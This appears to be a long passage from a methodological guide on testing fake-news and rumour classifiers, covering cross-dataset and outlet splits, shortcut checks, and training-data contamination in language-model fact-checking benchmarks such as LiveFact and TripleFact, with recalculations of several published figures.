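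The paper reports a macro-F1 of 0.005 for the failed test, but this can't be right. Accuracy was 50.1%, and a model that labels almost everything fake on balanced data has an F1 of about 0.67 for the fake class, so its macro-F1 is about 0.33. The reported figure matches the F1 of the real class alone. The model still failed the test, but 0.33 is the figure to compare with other studies.

The evidence that article length caused the collapse is also incomplete. Cutting every Ax-to-Grind article to at most 50 words and retraining the model lowered macro-F1 within the dataset only from 0.929 to 0.922. This suggests the model could also use the words themselves. But the cut did not remove the difference in length, because many real articles were already shorter than 50 words. The study also did not test the retrained model on Notri-Fact, which would have shown whether the cut prevented the collapse.

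Three further checks would give a clearer answer. The tester can:

- train a classifier on word count alone, and see how close it comes to the full model;
- keep only articles of at least 30 words in both classes, cut them all to 30, then retrain and repeat the cross-dataset test;
- leave the original model unchanged and shorten the Notri-Fact articles to 35 words. If many of its answers change from "fake" to "real", it is relying on length.

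Even without these checks, the tester should look for a shortcut in A when a model trained on A fails on B but one trained on B does fairly well on A. Counting the predicted labels also helps distinguish a model that gives almost every item the same label from one that makes many errors in both classes.

### Choosing a second dataset

The most useful second dataset differs from the first in the one respect the tester cares about and is otherwise as similar as possible. Its labels should describe the same kind of item, and the items in each class should be about as long as those in the training data. A classifier trained on the second dataset should clearly beat guessing under a strict split. The small FakeNewsNet set fails this last condition, so a poor score on it is uninformative.

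The 2019 and 2020 editions of NELA-GT, which follow the same labelling policy, come close to the ideal. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on the 2019 edition and tested it on the 2020 edition, and macro-F1 fell from 0.787 to 0.613. Some of that fall may come from changes in outlets and class balance. A tester could isolate the effect of the year by sampling articles from the outlets that appear in both editions and giving each outlet and class the same share in both years.

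Vocabulary gives a rough idea of how far apart two datasets are. Kochkina and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the frequency of word i in the test data and qᵢ its frequency in the training data. A value of 0 means that the frequencies are identical. Across their experiments, the divergence had a correlation of −0.76 with average accuracy. Part of that comes from including tests within a single dataset, where the vocabulary is naturally close and scores are high. For the eight comparisons between different datasets without added COVID-RV examples, the correlation is about −0.5. The measure can help a tester choose between candidate datasets, but it can't predict a score.

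Using several datasets makes a failure easier to explain. *Towards universal methods for fake news detection* (2022) used five, enough for 20 combinations of training and test data. If models trained on each of four datasets all fail on the fifth, the fifth is probably unusual or very hard. If only one model fails on all the other datasets, its training data is more likely to be the problem.

The tester can also order the datasets so that each step adds one main change. A classifier trained on ISOT might be tested first on political articles from other outlets in the same years, again with source-level labels, and then on fact-checked political articles of similar length. The next test could use only the opening sentences of those articles, and the last would use LIAR. A sharp fall in the score at the first step would suggest that the change of outlets was responsible. At the second step,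 the likely cause would be the change of labels, and at the third, the shorter text. If the score fell only on LIAR, the likely cause would be something particular to politicians' statements.

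## Which changes in the news hurt accuracy most

A tester who can run only one or two checks will want to start with the change that hurts accuracy most. Results from separate studies are a poor guide to which change that is, because the data, classifiers and measures all differ. For example, one text classifier lost 25 points of AUC on new outlets in NELA-GT-2018, and one rumour model lost 38 points of macro-F1 on new events in PHEME. Guessing scores about 50% on the first measure and about 33% on the second, so the rumour model's score could drop further before reaching the level of guessing.

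A fair comparison uses one corpus, one model and one measure. The training sets should also be similar in size and class mix, because withholding a kind of news leaves the classifier fewer examples to learn from. Suppose that withholding right-leaning outlets removes half of the unreliable training articles, while withholding a topic removes a fifth. The classifier may then do worse on right-leaning outlets partly because it had fewer unreliable articles to learn from. To check, the tester can go back to the full training set, randomly remove as many articles from each class as the withholding did, retrain, and see how much of the drop in accuracy still occurs.

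### Six ways to split the same articles

The misinfo-general benchmark comes closest to this design. Verhoeven and colleagues built it from 4.2 million articles that 488 outlets published between 2017 and 2022. They trained DeBERTa on the opening 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each article and kept the training settings the same throughout. Each of their six splits withholds a different kind of material:

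- Time: train on one year and test on the others, using only outlets that appear in the training year.
- Event: test on every article from 2020 to 2022 that contains a COVID-19 keyword, such as "lockdown" or "mask", and train on articles without any.
- Topic: group each year's articles into thousands of events and then into ten topics, and withhold the smallest topics, which together hold about 20% of the articles. For 2020 these were US local politics, crime and justice, armed conflict, and the Biden administration.
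- Outlet: withhold the smallest outlets, which together hold about 20% of the articles, while keeping the mix of political leanings similar in training and testing.
- Political leaning: withhold all left-leaning or all right-leaning outlets, and train on the opposite side and the centre.
- Type of misinformation: withhold either the outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) calls questionable or those it lists under conspiracy and pseudoscience, and add a sample of reliable articles to the test set.

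The table shows how the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) changed between articles similar to the training data and the withheld articles. The model averaged 0.46 on a random split.

| Withheld from training | Change in MCC |
|---|---|
| COVID-19 | +0.03 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience outlets | Little or none |
| Smallest topics | −0.08 |
| Smallest outlets | −0.10 |
| Other years | −0.13 |
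| Left-leaning outlets | −0.19 |
| Questionable outlets | −0.20 |
| Right-leaning outlets | −0.37 |

The three largest losses all come from withholding a whole class of outlets. Every left-leaning or right-leaning outlet in those tests was also new to the model, and new outlets alone account for a loss of about 0.10. Subtracting that leaves a loss of roughly 0.09 for the left and 0.27 for the right due to the unfamiliar political leaning. These estimates are approximate because the outlet split tested small outlets, while the political splits included large ones.

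Training size probably explains some of the rest. Most of the unreliable outlets in the collection lean right, so withholding right-leaning outlets removes many examples of unreliable news from training. Questionable outlets supplied about 66% of the unreliable articles in 2020, compared with 31% for conspiracy and pseudoscience outlets, so withholding them removed about twice as many unreliable examples. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that questionable outlets are harder to recognise because they imitate reliable ones, whereas conspiracy sites write about separate subjects. That may be right, but the larger loss of training examples may also contribute. Removing two thirds of the unreliable articles at random would show how much that loss matters.

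The −0.10 figure for new outlets probably understates the drop. The most prolific tenth of outlets wrote 40–60% of each year's articles, so an average over articles largely reflects those outlets. Averaging over outlets would give a better estimate for a platform where small new sites keep appearing.

Verhoeven and colleagues also checked whether the outlet and topic splits tested the same articles. In 2022, 13% of the articles in either test set were in both, compared with 10% for random draws of the same size, so the two tests measure mostly different things.

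### Separating time from a change of outlets

The loss in performance on other years is harder to interpret. Verhoeven and colleagues report an average MCC of 0.46 within the training year and 0.33 outside it, but their scores for individual years suggest a smaller loss.

| Test year | Trained on 2017 | Trained on 2018 | Trained on 2019 | Trained on 2020 | Trained on 2021 | Trained on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
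| 2017 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 2018 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 2019 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2020 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 2021 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 2022 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The 30 scores outside the training year average 0.40, a loss of 0.06 instead of 0.13. The paper does not explain the difference. Half of the 30 tests train on a later year and test on an earlier one, which a classifier in use would rarely have to do. In the other 15, the average loss was 0.05.

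Distance in time does not explain the pattern well. The model trained on 2018 articles scored 0.29 on articles from 2017, while the model trained on 2022 articles scored 0.33 on them. The 2018 model also did slightly better on 2019 articles than on 2018 articles.

The set of outlets changed over the years. Of all the outlets that appear in either 2021 or 2022, 89% appear in both, compared with 16% for 2017 and 2022. Across the 30 tests, MCC correlates at 0.66 with this overlap and at −0.41 with the number of years between training and testing. The two explanations are hard to separate because years further apart also share fewer outlets (a correlation of −0.72). After controlling for overlap, though, the number of years is almost unrelated to MCC.

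Restricting the tests to familiar outlets did not remove the problem, because each pair of training and test years then had a different set of test outlets. From the published counts, the model trained on 2017 was tested on about 66 outlets in 2022, while the one trained on 2021 was tested on about 370. The class mix also changed, with unreliable articles making up 39% of the 2017 collection but 24–29% in later years. Using equal numbers of articles from the outlets present in all six years would avoid both problems.

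Verma compared the effects of new topics and later dates on ISOT using better-matched data. His two training sets had 24,326 and 25,758 articles, and his test sets were 11.9% and 11.3% fake. His best linear classifier had an average precision of 0.9475 on new topics and 0.9964 on later articles, compared with 0.9995 on a random split. DistilBERT lost 12.9 points on new topics. Verma concludes that house style stayed stable over 2016 and 2017, so a split by date did not expose the classifier's reliance on it. The topic split also changed which sections of the fake news sites the articles came from, so the loss may not be due to subject matter alone.

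### Why COVID-19 did no harm

MCC was 0.03 higher on articles about the pandemic, even though the pandemic brought a new vocabulary and a great deal of false news. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this to established outlets writing about the pandemic much as they wrote about everything else. The result looks hard to reconcile with those from the rumour datasets, where models lost most of their advantage over guessing when the test events were new.

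One reason for the difference is that the model had trained on other articles by the same outlets from the same years, so whatever it had learned about their style still applied. The articles were also long, averaging about 430 tokens even after being cut off at 512. New names and terms change only a small part of an article that long, but they may make up much of a tweet.

The labels matter even more, because an article from a questionable outlet counts as unreliable whether it is about face masks or taxes. The model therefore did not have to know whether any claim about masks was true. In PHEME, the correct label depends on what happened in that event, which the model cannot learn from earlier events. The hand check of 157 articles also suggested that source labels are wrong for many articles, so a model could score well on pandemic coverage while classifying many true stories as unreliable.

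Verhoeven and colleagues also accepted many unrelated articles in the test set, matched by words such as "mask", to keep pandemic vocabulary out of training. Those articles would have made the test easier if they resembled the training data. The pandemic is only one event, and another might have given a different result, since accuracy on the five large PHEME events ranged from 34% to 65%.

The two sets of results are compatible because a classifier can recognise a familiar outlet's reporting on a new subject and still be unable to tell a true rumour from a false one. The COVID-19 result is therefore no reason for a newsroom to trust a classifier's verdict on a breaking story. A more demanding COVID-19 test would withhold a fifth of the outlets as well as articles about the pandemic, and label a sample of the test articles individually.

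### New topics and new outlets compared

Przybyła (2020), in *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, compared random, topic-based and source-based tests. His corpus has 103,219 pages from 223 websites. The 205 non-credible sites come from PolitiFact's lists of fake news and impostor sites, and the 18 credible ones are outlets that more people trusted than distrusted in a Pew Research Center survey. He sorted the pages into 100 topics by vocabulary. For each test, he divided the pages, topics or websites into five groups and withheld one group at a time.

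He compared two general-purpose classifiers with two that he designed to depend less on particular sites. His style-based model uses sequences of parts of speech and word categories, such as emotional words, instead of the words themselves. His neural network scores each sentence and averages the results, so that one sentence naming the website can't determine the classification. The table gives accuracy in percent.

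| Model | Random pages | New topics | New websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 99.1 | 98.9 | 70.8 |
| BERT | 99.8 | 99.7 | 79.6 |
| Style-based model | 92.7 | 91.7 | 81.0 |
| Sentence-averaging network | 89.9 | 89.2 | 82.5 |

New topics lowered every model's accuracy by about one point or less, while new websites lowered it by 7 to 28 points. The network was the least accurate model on random pages but the most accurate on new websites. The bag-of-words model's 28-point drop on new websites is much clearer than the differences among the top three models there, which are too small to rank them with confidence because Przybyła divided the websites only once and each test group contained three or four credible outlets.

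The topic test was fairly mild. Several of the 100 topics covered closely related parts of US politics, so withholding a fifth of the topics left similar material in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues withheld much broader topics and found a loss almost as large as the one for new outlets. Testers who use software to find topics should therefore merge related ones before splitting the data.

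### The effect of having few outlets in training

Przybyła's models may have lost so much accuracy on new websites because they were trained on so few credible ones. Misinfo-general, by comparison, has between 183 and 189 reliable outlets in each year from 2020 to 2022.

Keeping only the most prolific outlet in each category widened the gap in MCC between familiar and unseen outlets from 0.1 to 0.5. These smallest training sets kept, on average, 11% of the outlets and 28% of the articles, so some of the widening could come from having fewer articles. That is unlikely to be the main cause, since the 2017 model had the highest score of any model on its own year with only about 100,000 articles in the whole collection. Training a control on a random 28% of the articles from all the outlets would show how much the number of articles matters. The gap can also widen because familiar outlets become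 easier to classify when there are only a few of them, so a paper should report both scores as well as the difference.

The result suggests that developers should add new outlets before adding more articles from those already included. Testers should check how many outlets supplied each class. A dataset with only eighteen credible outlets, or one in the case of ISOT, warrants caution even if it has tens of thousands of articles.

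### Which outlets the model gets wrong

Verhoeven and colleagues also estimated typical accuracy for each type of outlet on the random split, where the model had trained on other articles from most of the same outlets. The table gives their estimates in percent.

| Type of outlet | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 86 | 93 | 79 |
| Questionable | 46 | 46 | 31 |
| Conspiracy or pseudoscience | 32 | 79 | 31 |
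| Satire | 7 | – | 14 |

The model labelled most articles from unreliable outlets as reliable, except those from conspiracy and pseudoscience outlets in the political centre. It performed worst on satire, probably because satire made up less than 2% of the articles in every year. It also performed badly on right-leaning outlets, both reliable and questionable, even when their articles were in the training data. This suggests that the loss of 0.37 is not due only to missing examples.

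Each tenfold increase in the number of training articles from an outlet multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.91. If the model is right half the time about an outlet with 10 training articles, it would be right about 78% of the time about an outlet with 1,000, because the odds would be 1.91² ≈ 3.65 times as high.

More extreme conspiracy sites were also easier, but by less than the paper states. The odds rise by a factor of 1.21 for each step on MBFC's five-point conspiracy scale, so the four steps from bottom to top multiply the odds by 1.21⁴ ≈ 2.1. The paper gives 4.84, which is 1.21 multiplied by four.

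### Four tests on rumours

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments*, tested rumour models on new events, platforms, datasets and dates. Their results can't rank the four changes, because each test uses different data:

- For new events, they trained on three PHEME events and tested on Ferguson, Prince and Ebola.
- For a new platform, they trained on Twitter posts and tested on Reddit posts from RumourEval 2019, a collection of 445 conversations.
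- For a new dataset, they trained on PHEME and tested on Twitter15 and Twitter16 combined.
- For later dates, they tested on the last 300 posts in that combined dataset.

The tests differ in their number of classes and training examples. The event test also has an unusual mix of labels, because it includes the Ferguson and Prince events, where nearly all the rumours share one verdict.

The study is more useful for comparing models within each test. On a random split of the combined Twitter data, the graph network BiGCN had a macro-F1 of 75.4%. MDE, which compares the emotions in a post with those in its replies, had 56.6%. Liu and colleagues report that MDE did better than BiGCN in the generalisation tests, where BiGCN came last among the models they had trained. As in Przybyła's comparison, results on the random split poorly predicted which model would do best on new material.

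### Where to start when time is short

If a classifier uses source-level labels, the first test should be on outlets left out of training. Zhou and colleagues recommend splitting by both outlet and date, although they found no evidence that their models exploited the overlap in dates. A tester can measure the effects of new outlets and later dates with one trained classifier. The tester can train it on articles from 80% of the outlets, published in the first nine months of a year, keep some articles from those outlets and months for testing, and then score the classifier on four groups of articles. The MCC values here are invented.

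| Test outlets | Same months | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Unseen | 0.36 | 0.33 |

In this example, the classifier's score drops by 0.03 on later news and by 0.10 on new outlets, and the drop when both change is their sum, 0.13. If that combined drop were 0.20 instead, the score would be falling much faster over time on new outlets than on familiar ones, and neither test alone would have shown this. Repeating the run with several draws of outlets matters more than adding test months, because results vary so much from one draw to another.

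A tester can break down the same predictions by political leaning and type of outlet without retraining the classifier. If it does much worse on one group than on the others, the next step is to retrain it without that whole group. In their political split, Faye and colleagues withheld right-leaning mainstream outlets but divided the propaganda articles at random. A tester should withhold both the reliable and the unreliable outlets on one side of the political spectrum, or only one class will be new to the classifier.

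A topic split can come third, with broad topics and the same outlets in the training and test sets. A longer temporal test is less urgent for finding shortcuts, but it should come first if the classifier will judge a fixed list of known outlets for a year or more without retraining.

When the data are short social media posts labeled by story, the tester should start with new events, because posts about the same story often share both wording and a label.

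## Testing language models that may already have read the news

*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether claims published after a language model's training cut-off are new to the model. One example is a late-2025 claim that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. The claim appeared after the stated August 2025 cut-off of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. But Scarborough had cancelled its display in 2022 and the BBC had covered the story, so a model could confirm the claim without looking anything up.

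A split controls which labelled items a classifier trains on, but not what a language model learned in pretraining, when its developers trained it on much of the web. In *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built 30,706 articles from events described in Wikipedia and let no source document supply both training and test articles. This source-disjoint split is careful, but a language model pretrained on Wikipedia may have been trained on the source documents for both sets.

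### Three routes to the answer

A language model may have memorised the test items. LIAR has been public since 2017, so a model may have seen its statements together with PolitiFact's verdicts. New datasets don't stay clean for long either, because people quickly copy them to other repositories, forums and derived datasets (*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, 2026). Testers can rarely confirm that a model has seen a test item, because the developers of closed models don't disclose their training data. Some methods look for text that a model predicts suspiciously well, but *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) notes that these signals can be weak in modern models.

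A model that has never seen a test item may also have learned how the event turned out or what reputation the outlet has, which can be enough to predict the label. This matters most for source-level labels. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings on the web, so a model that recognises an outlet may also have learned its rating. Testing on newer articles from the same outlet doesn't prevent this, because the outlet's reputation is older than the articles.

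A search tool is a third route by which later information can reach a model. A model that searches the web may find a fact-check published weeks after the story it is judging, even if its training data includes nothing published after the story. Turning off the search tool prevents this but does not block the other two routes.

### Language models on misinfo-general

Verhoeven and colleagues compared language models with the DeBERTa classifier they had trained on misinfo-general. They gave each language model the first 512 tokens of an article and asked whether the article was reliable, without providing any labelled examples. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, was pretrained on a great deal of news but still classified reliability poorly. Its MCC was 0.25, well below the 0.46 achieved by DeBERTa on articles from the year it was trained on.

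Two reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did much better. To save money, Verhoeven and colleagues tested them on about 28,000 articles, with two from each combination of outlet and topic and at most 120 per outlet.

| Model | F1, unreliable | F1, reliable | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
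| DeBERTa, trained on the dataset | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that prior knowledge explains part of this lead. The articles date from 2017 to 2022, well before the models. In their written reasoning, the models also often referred to people and publishers quoted in the articles, whose reliability was already known. The researchers conclude that the results probably overestimate how well the reasoning models would generalise.

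It is reasonable to suspect that the reasoning models lead because they know the outlets' reputations, but the comparison doesn't establish this. The balanced sample gives small outlets more weight, and DeBERTa does worst on outlets with few training articles. The reasoning models had no such training, so the sample disadvantages only DeBERTa. A better test would use outlets that launched after the models' cut-off. If the reasoning models kept their lead there, knowledge of the outlets' reputations could not explain it.

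### Finding where a model's knowledge ends

To test a model only on later news, the tester has to know when its training data ends. The developer's stated date, the model's own answer and the date suggested by its performance can all differ. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports three different dates for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. OpenAI's stated cut-off was July 2024, the model's answer was September 2021, and its responses to questions about events after September 2023 were unreliable.

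Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, measured where models' knowledge ends using 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They asked multiple-choice questions about each period and discounted facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They placed the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its two-quarter average accuracy stayed above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 accuracy and chance. If a model scored 80% on those years and chance was 27%, the midpoint would be 53.5%.

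A tester could do the same with news by writing questions about well-documented events from each month. Asking the model what it knows is much less reliable. GPT-5 chose the correct value for 76% of the controlled facts but selected "I know this value" for only 38% of the full set. It got 61% of the facts it didn't claim to know right. Telling a model to answer as if it were an earlier date doesn't stop it from using later knowledge. With that instruction, the share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

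A measured boundary shows where a model's knowledge becomes sparse, but the model may still have learned about a few prominent stories from later months. Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance on the financial facts after mid-2021, although its stated cut-off is December 2023, so using the 2021 date for a news test would be risky. Taking the later of the two dates and leaving a margin is safer. Using only news published after the release of the exact version under test is safer still, since its developers can't have trained it on news that did not yet exist.

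That protection applies only while the version stays the same. Qian and colleagues warn that a company may change the model behind an online service, and they left out one model because they could not verify which version they were getting. The tester should record the full version name and the date of every run, or can avoid the problem by using a model with downloadable weights.

Tests on unseen events also go out of date as newer models are trained on later news. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gives 16 February 2026 as the latest reported training cut-off among the models it evaluated. A benchmark built from the news of November 2025 no longer tests a model with that cut-off on unseen events.

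### Later claims that older knowledge can settle

Even with a correct cut-off date, a test set can still contain claims like the one about the walrus. *Retrieved but Not Read* collected facts that had changed after its February threshold and excluded any change announced before the start of that month. One model, Luna, still answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without searching. In news, court dates, elections and planned laws give models similar chances to infer the answer.

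He and colleagues measured how common the problem is in fact-checking. They collected 901 English-language claims from the last three months of 2025, all checked by recognised fact-checking organisations, and tested six language models. For each claim:

1. The model wrote a fact-checking article from memory.
2. GPT-4o-mini extracted the separate pieces of evidence from this article and from the fact-checkers' own article.
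3. A program paired the two sets of evidence, one to one, so that the total similarity was as high as possible.
4. The score was that total divided by the number of pieces of evidence in the fact-checkers' article.

If the fact-checkers used four pieces of evidence and the model's article matched three of them, with similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the score would be 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. He and colleagues flagged a claim when its score reached the threshold on all three similarity measures, one based on shared wording and two on meaning.

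They flagged from 17% of the claims (for GPT-5.2) to 29% (for Qwen3.5-122B, an Alibaba model with no published cut-off). Sometimes one old fact was enough for the model to judge a claim, as with the walrus, and sometimes it could combine several. For example, the claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028 was new, but a model could reject it by combining the older facts that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30.

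These percentages are approximate, because the two measures of meaning agreed with human judgements on only 76% and 82% of a sample of 180 claims. The method also flagged more claims for GPT-4o-mini, with a cut-off of October 2023, than for GPT-5.2, with a cut-off almost two years later. The flags therefore can't mainly reflect knowledge of recent events. They probably reflect knowledge of long-established facts and how closely a model's articles resemble those of fact-checkers.

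All six models did better on the flagged claims when they used a fact-checking program with web search. The largest difference in macro-F1 was for Gemini 3.0 Flash, which scored 61.2% on flagged claims and 49.9% on the others. It had the best score of the six on the flagged claims, while GPT-5.2 had the best on the rest. He and colleagues describe this 11-point difference as inflation, but the effect on the whole benchmark is much smaller because only a fifth of the claims were flagged for that model. Its overall accuracy was

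0.20 × 74.6 + 0.80 × 66.8 ≈ 68.4%,

which is 1.6 points above its accuracy on the unflagged claims. Some of the difference may also arise because a claim that contradicts a well-known fact is easier to check.

Removing every claim flagged for any of the six models on any measure left only 154 of the 901 claims. Of these, 68% were false, so always answering "refuted" would have been more accurate than the best model, which reached 63.6%. The models did beat this baseline on macro-F1, where the highest score was 55.9%.

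Asking a model to sort the claims would be simpler but less trustworthy. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini about 20 events and dropped 12 that it reported knowing. The study then used 240 false claims about the other eight events. For 122 of these claims, the model reported needing only general knowledge, such as knowing that the World Economic Forum doesn't put microchips in people. The results for GPT-5 suggest that such reports can miss much of what a model has learned.

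### Comparing scores before and after the cut-off

If contamination inflates a model's score, the score should be lower on claims published after the model's training cut-off. He et al. cite three earlier studies that tested this. One found a decline, one found no abrupt drop, and one found a decline only for true claims.

*CAAFC* (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B evidence retrieved for each claim and tested it on 196 claims published on or after the model's release date. The model was 90.8% accurate, nearly the same as on older claims, and the study concludes that it relied mainly on the evidence. This is plausible, but the result would look the same if the retrieved pages had included fact-checks of claims from both periods. The tester should search the evidence for published verdicts before drawing that conclusion.

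In a before-and-after comparison, as in any temporal split, the later claims may be harder. Adding an older model as a control helps. Suppose model A has a cut-off of December 2023 and model B one of August 2025. The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Model | Claims from 2024 | Claims from late 2025 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, cut-off December 2023 | 62% | 58% | 4 points |
| B, cut-off August 2025 | 74% | 61% | 13 points |

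Both sets of claims are newer than model A's training data, so its four-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the later claims are. Model B's drop is nine points larger, which is a rough estimate of what it gained from training on news from 2024, assuming the later claims are harder for both models by the same amount. If the models can search, they should also search the same saved pages.

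### LiveFact: evidence limited by date

*LiveFact* tests what a model can conclude from the evidence available at a given time. Its first edition covers 737 events that appeared in the world section of Google News in November 2025. For each event, the researchers searched for evidence up to each of three dates: three days before the headline, the day of the headline, and three days after it. They collected 25,064 pieces of evidence, about 34 per event. To respect copyright, each piece consists only of a web page's title, the outlet's name and the date.

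OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote 4,392 claims, of which 1,468 were real, 1,451 fake and 1,473 ambiguous. One real claim was that three Chinese astronauts were stranded after debris damaged their return capsule. The fake claim about the same event cited a leaked bulletin about their dwindling oxygen, and the ambiguous one was that officials had timed a docking to suit state television. The researchers reviewed every claim in at least three rounds.

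The models' verdicts were scored against final labels, which never change, and against evidence-based labels, which become "ambiguous" whenever a human expert could not reach a verdict from the evidence so far. Three days before the headline, 3,698 of the claims were ambiguous. The number fell to 1,598 on the day of the headline and 1,489 three days after it.

*LiveFact* covers 22 models, 18 of them in its main comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of these models. The last column averages 12 scores, which are accuracy and macro-F1 for each date and each set of labels. The bottom row is calculated from the label counts.

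| Model | 3 days before, final labels | 3 days before, evidence-based labels | 3 days after, final labels | Average of 12 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3 | 66.7 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.8 | 62.2 | 81.8 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.9 | 68.4 | 81.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 80.7 | 77.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.7 | 78.7 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.9 | 23.7 | 69.8 | 55.9 |
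| Always "ambiguous" | 33.5 | 84.2 | 33.5 | – |

The top four averages are within a point of each other, too close to rank the models. The second column is more informative because it shows that Llama-3.3-70B kept giving definite verdicts when the evidence could not support them, whereas GPT-5.2 usually answered "ambiguous".

*LiveFact* subtracts the first column from the second and treats a large difference as a sign that a model recognises missing evidence. Llama-3.1-8B has one of the best results on this measure, at 38 points. But a program that always answered "ambiguous" would score 51, and Llama-3.1-8B was right only half the time once the evidence was available. The difference is useful only alongside accuracy on the later evidence.

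Technical settings can also make a model's score understate its ability. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 72.1% when the researchers allowed it 1,024 tokens per answer, but only 26.1% with 128, because it ran out of tokens before giving a verdict. Testers should count missing verdicts before attributing a low score to poor judgement.

The main weakness of *LiveFact* is that a language model wrote its claims, using separate instructions for each class. For ambiguous claims, the suggested techniques included stating a public figure's private motive as fact. A model could therefore learn to recognise the style of each class. Three days before the headline, a model that judged every verifiable claim correctly and called all the others ambiguous would score 49.3% against the final labels. Six models scored higher, so they must have correctly classified some claims that the evidence could not settle, which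 suggests that wording or background knowledge helped. Training a simple classifier on the claims without the evidence would show how well their wording predicts the class.

The line between "fake" and "ambiguous" is also uncertain. On the day of the headline, GPT-5.2 called only three of 1,390 fake claims real, but it called 147 ambiguous and gave no answer for 83. *LiveFact* attributes these errors to excessive caution. In one case, though, it labels as fake a claim that a US diplomat had privately demanded the release of exactly 200 prisoners, and "ambiguous" seems defensible when the only evidence is page titles.

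Restricting evidence by date doesn't always exclude later information, because a publisher may edit a page or its title without changing the date. A page dated 3 November can therefore contain information from 10 November. Saving pages as they appear is the surest protection against this. Evidence that meets the date limit can also be about the wrong event. Wang and colleagues point out that when similar events involving the same person recur, a search may return plausible evidence about an earlier one. Restricting evidence by date also doesn't remove what the model has already learned.

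The researchers repeated the test with eight models on 4,222 claims from December 2025. Seven models' averages changed by at most 2.5 points. (The published average for Qwen3-32B is 61.9%, but its 12 scores average 65.7%.) DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 5.3 points and rose from fifth to third. The repeat provides little evidence about contamination, because all eight models were too old to have trained on either month's claims.

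### Replacing the names

To detect memorised items, testers can replace the names of people, organisations and places with fictional ones and keep the rest of the story. If the evidence still supports the same verdict, a model that reasons from it should give the same answer. *LiveFact* combines two results of this test into a contamination score:

score = accuracy gap × share of changed verdicts × 100.

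The gap is the score with the original names minus the score with fictional ones. *LiveFact* averages it over accuracy and macro-F1.

The researchers tried it out by deliberately training three models on the November claims and their answers. For Qwen3-30B, the gap after this training was 15.24 points, and 33.99% of the verdicts changed when the names did. The score was

0.1524 × 0.3399 × 100 = 5.18.

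Before the training, the published score was 0.08, calculated from a gap of 4.90 points and 1.53% changed verdicts. The 1.53% must be too low, because each one-point change in accuracy requires at least 1% of verdicts to change, and the model's accuracy changed by an average of 7.9 points across the six comparisons. The score should therefore have been at least 0.39. For another model, Qwen3-4B, the "before" scores are a copy of a different model's. The contrast between trained and untrained models holds despite these errors, but the exact scores before training are unreliable.

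The accuracy figures for Qwen3-30B, measured against the final labels with evidence up to three days after the headline, show a more basic limit.

| | Original names | Fictional names |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the answers | 77.0% | 71.4% |
| After training on the answers | 99.9% | 84.8% |

Replacing the names with fictional ones revealed the contamination, but the model still scored 13 points higher after seeing the answers. It may have recognised the dates, numbers and sequence of events, or learned how o4-mini writes fake claims. *LiveFact* also leaves the names of news outlets unchanged in the evidence, so the test can't show whether a model relies on their reputations.

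The experiment is an extreme case because the model was trained on the answers three times. Ordinary contamination, such as one fact-check among trillions of words, would probably have a much weaker effect. The gap and the score would also both be zero if 30% of the verdicts changed but as many became right as became wrong, so testers should report the gap and the share of changed verdicts separately.

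Replacing names can lower accuracy even when the model has not memorised the story, because the text may become less natural or lose useful background. Making the same replacements in news published after the model's training cut-off helps estimate the size of this effect. If accuracy falls by 5 points on new stories and 15 on old ones, about 10 points of the fall on old stories may come from prior knowledge.

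### TripleFact

*TripleFact* (Xu and Yan, 2025) tested 17 models using name replacement and two kinds of new material. The first was 200 stories, half of them fake, that people wrote in the style of recent PolitiFact items. For the second, a program collected posts on trending topics from X every six hours for a week. GPT-4o-mini turned the posts into claims, and each model judged them using the top ten Google results. Fact-checkers labeled the claims several days later.

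Of these designs, recording a model's verdict before any fact-check exists gives the strongest protection, because neither the training data nor a search can contain the answer. Researchers must then wait for fact-checks, and stories that fact-checkers never settle provide no labels. Xu and Yan could not release the posts, so other researchers can repeat the method but not the same test.

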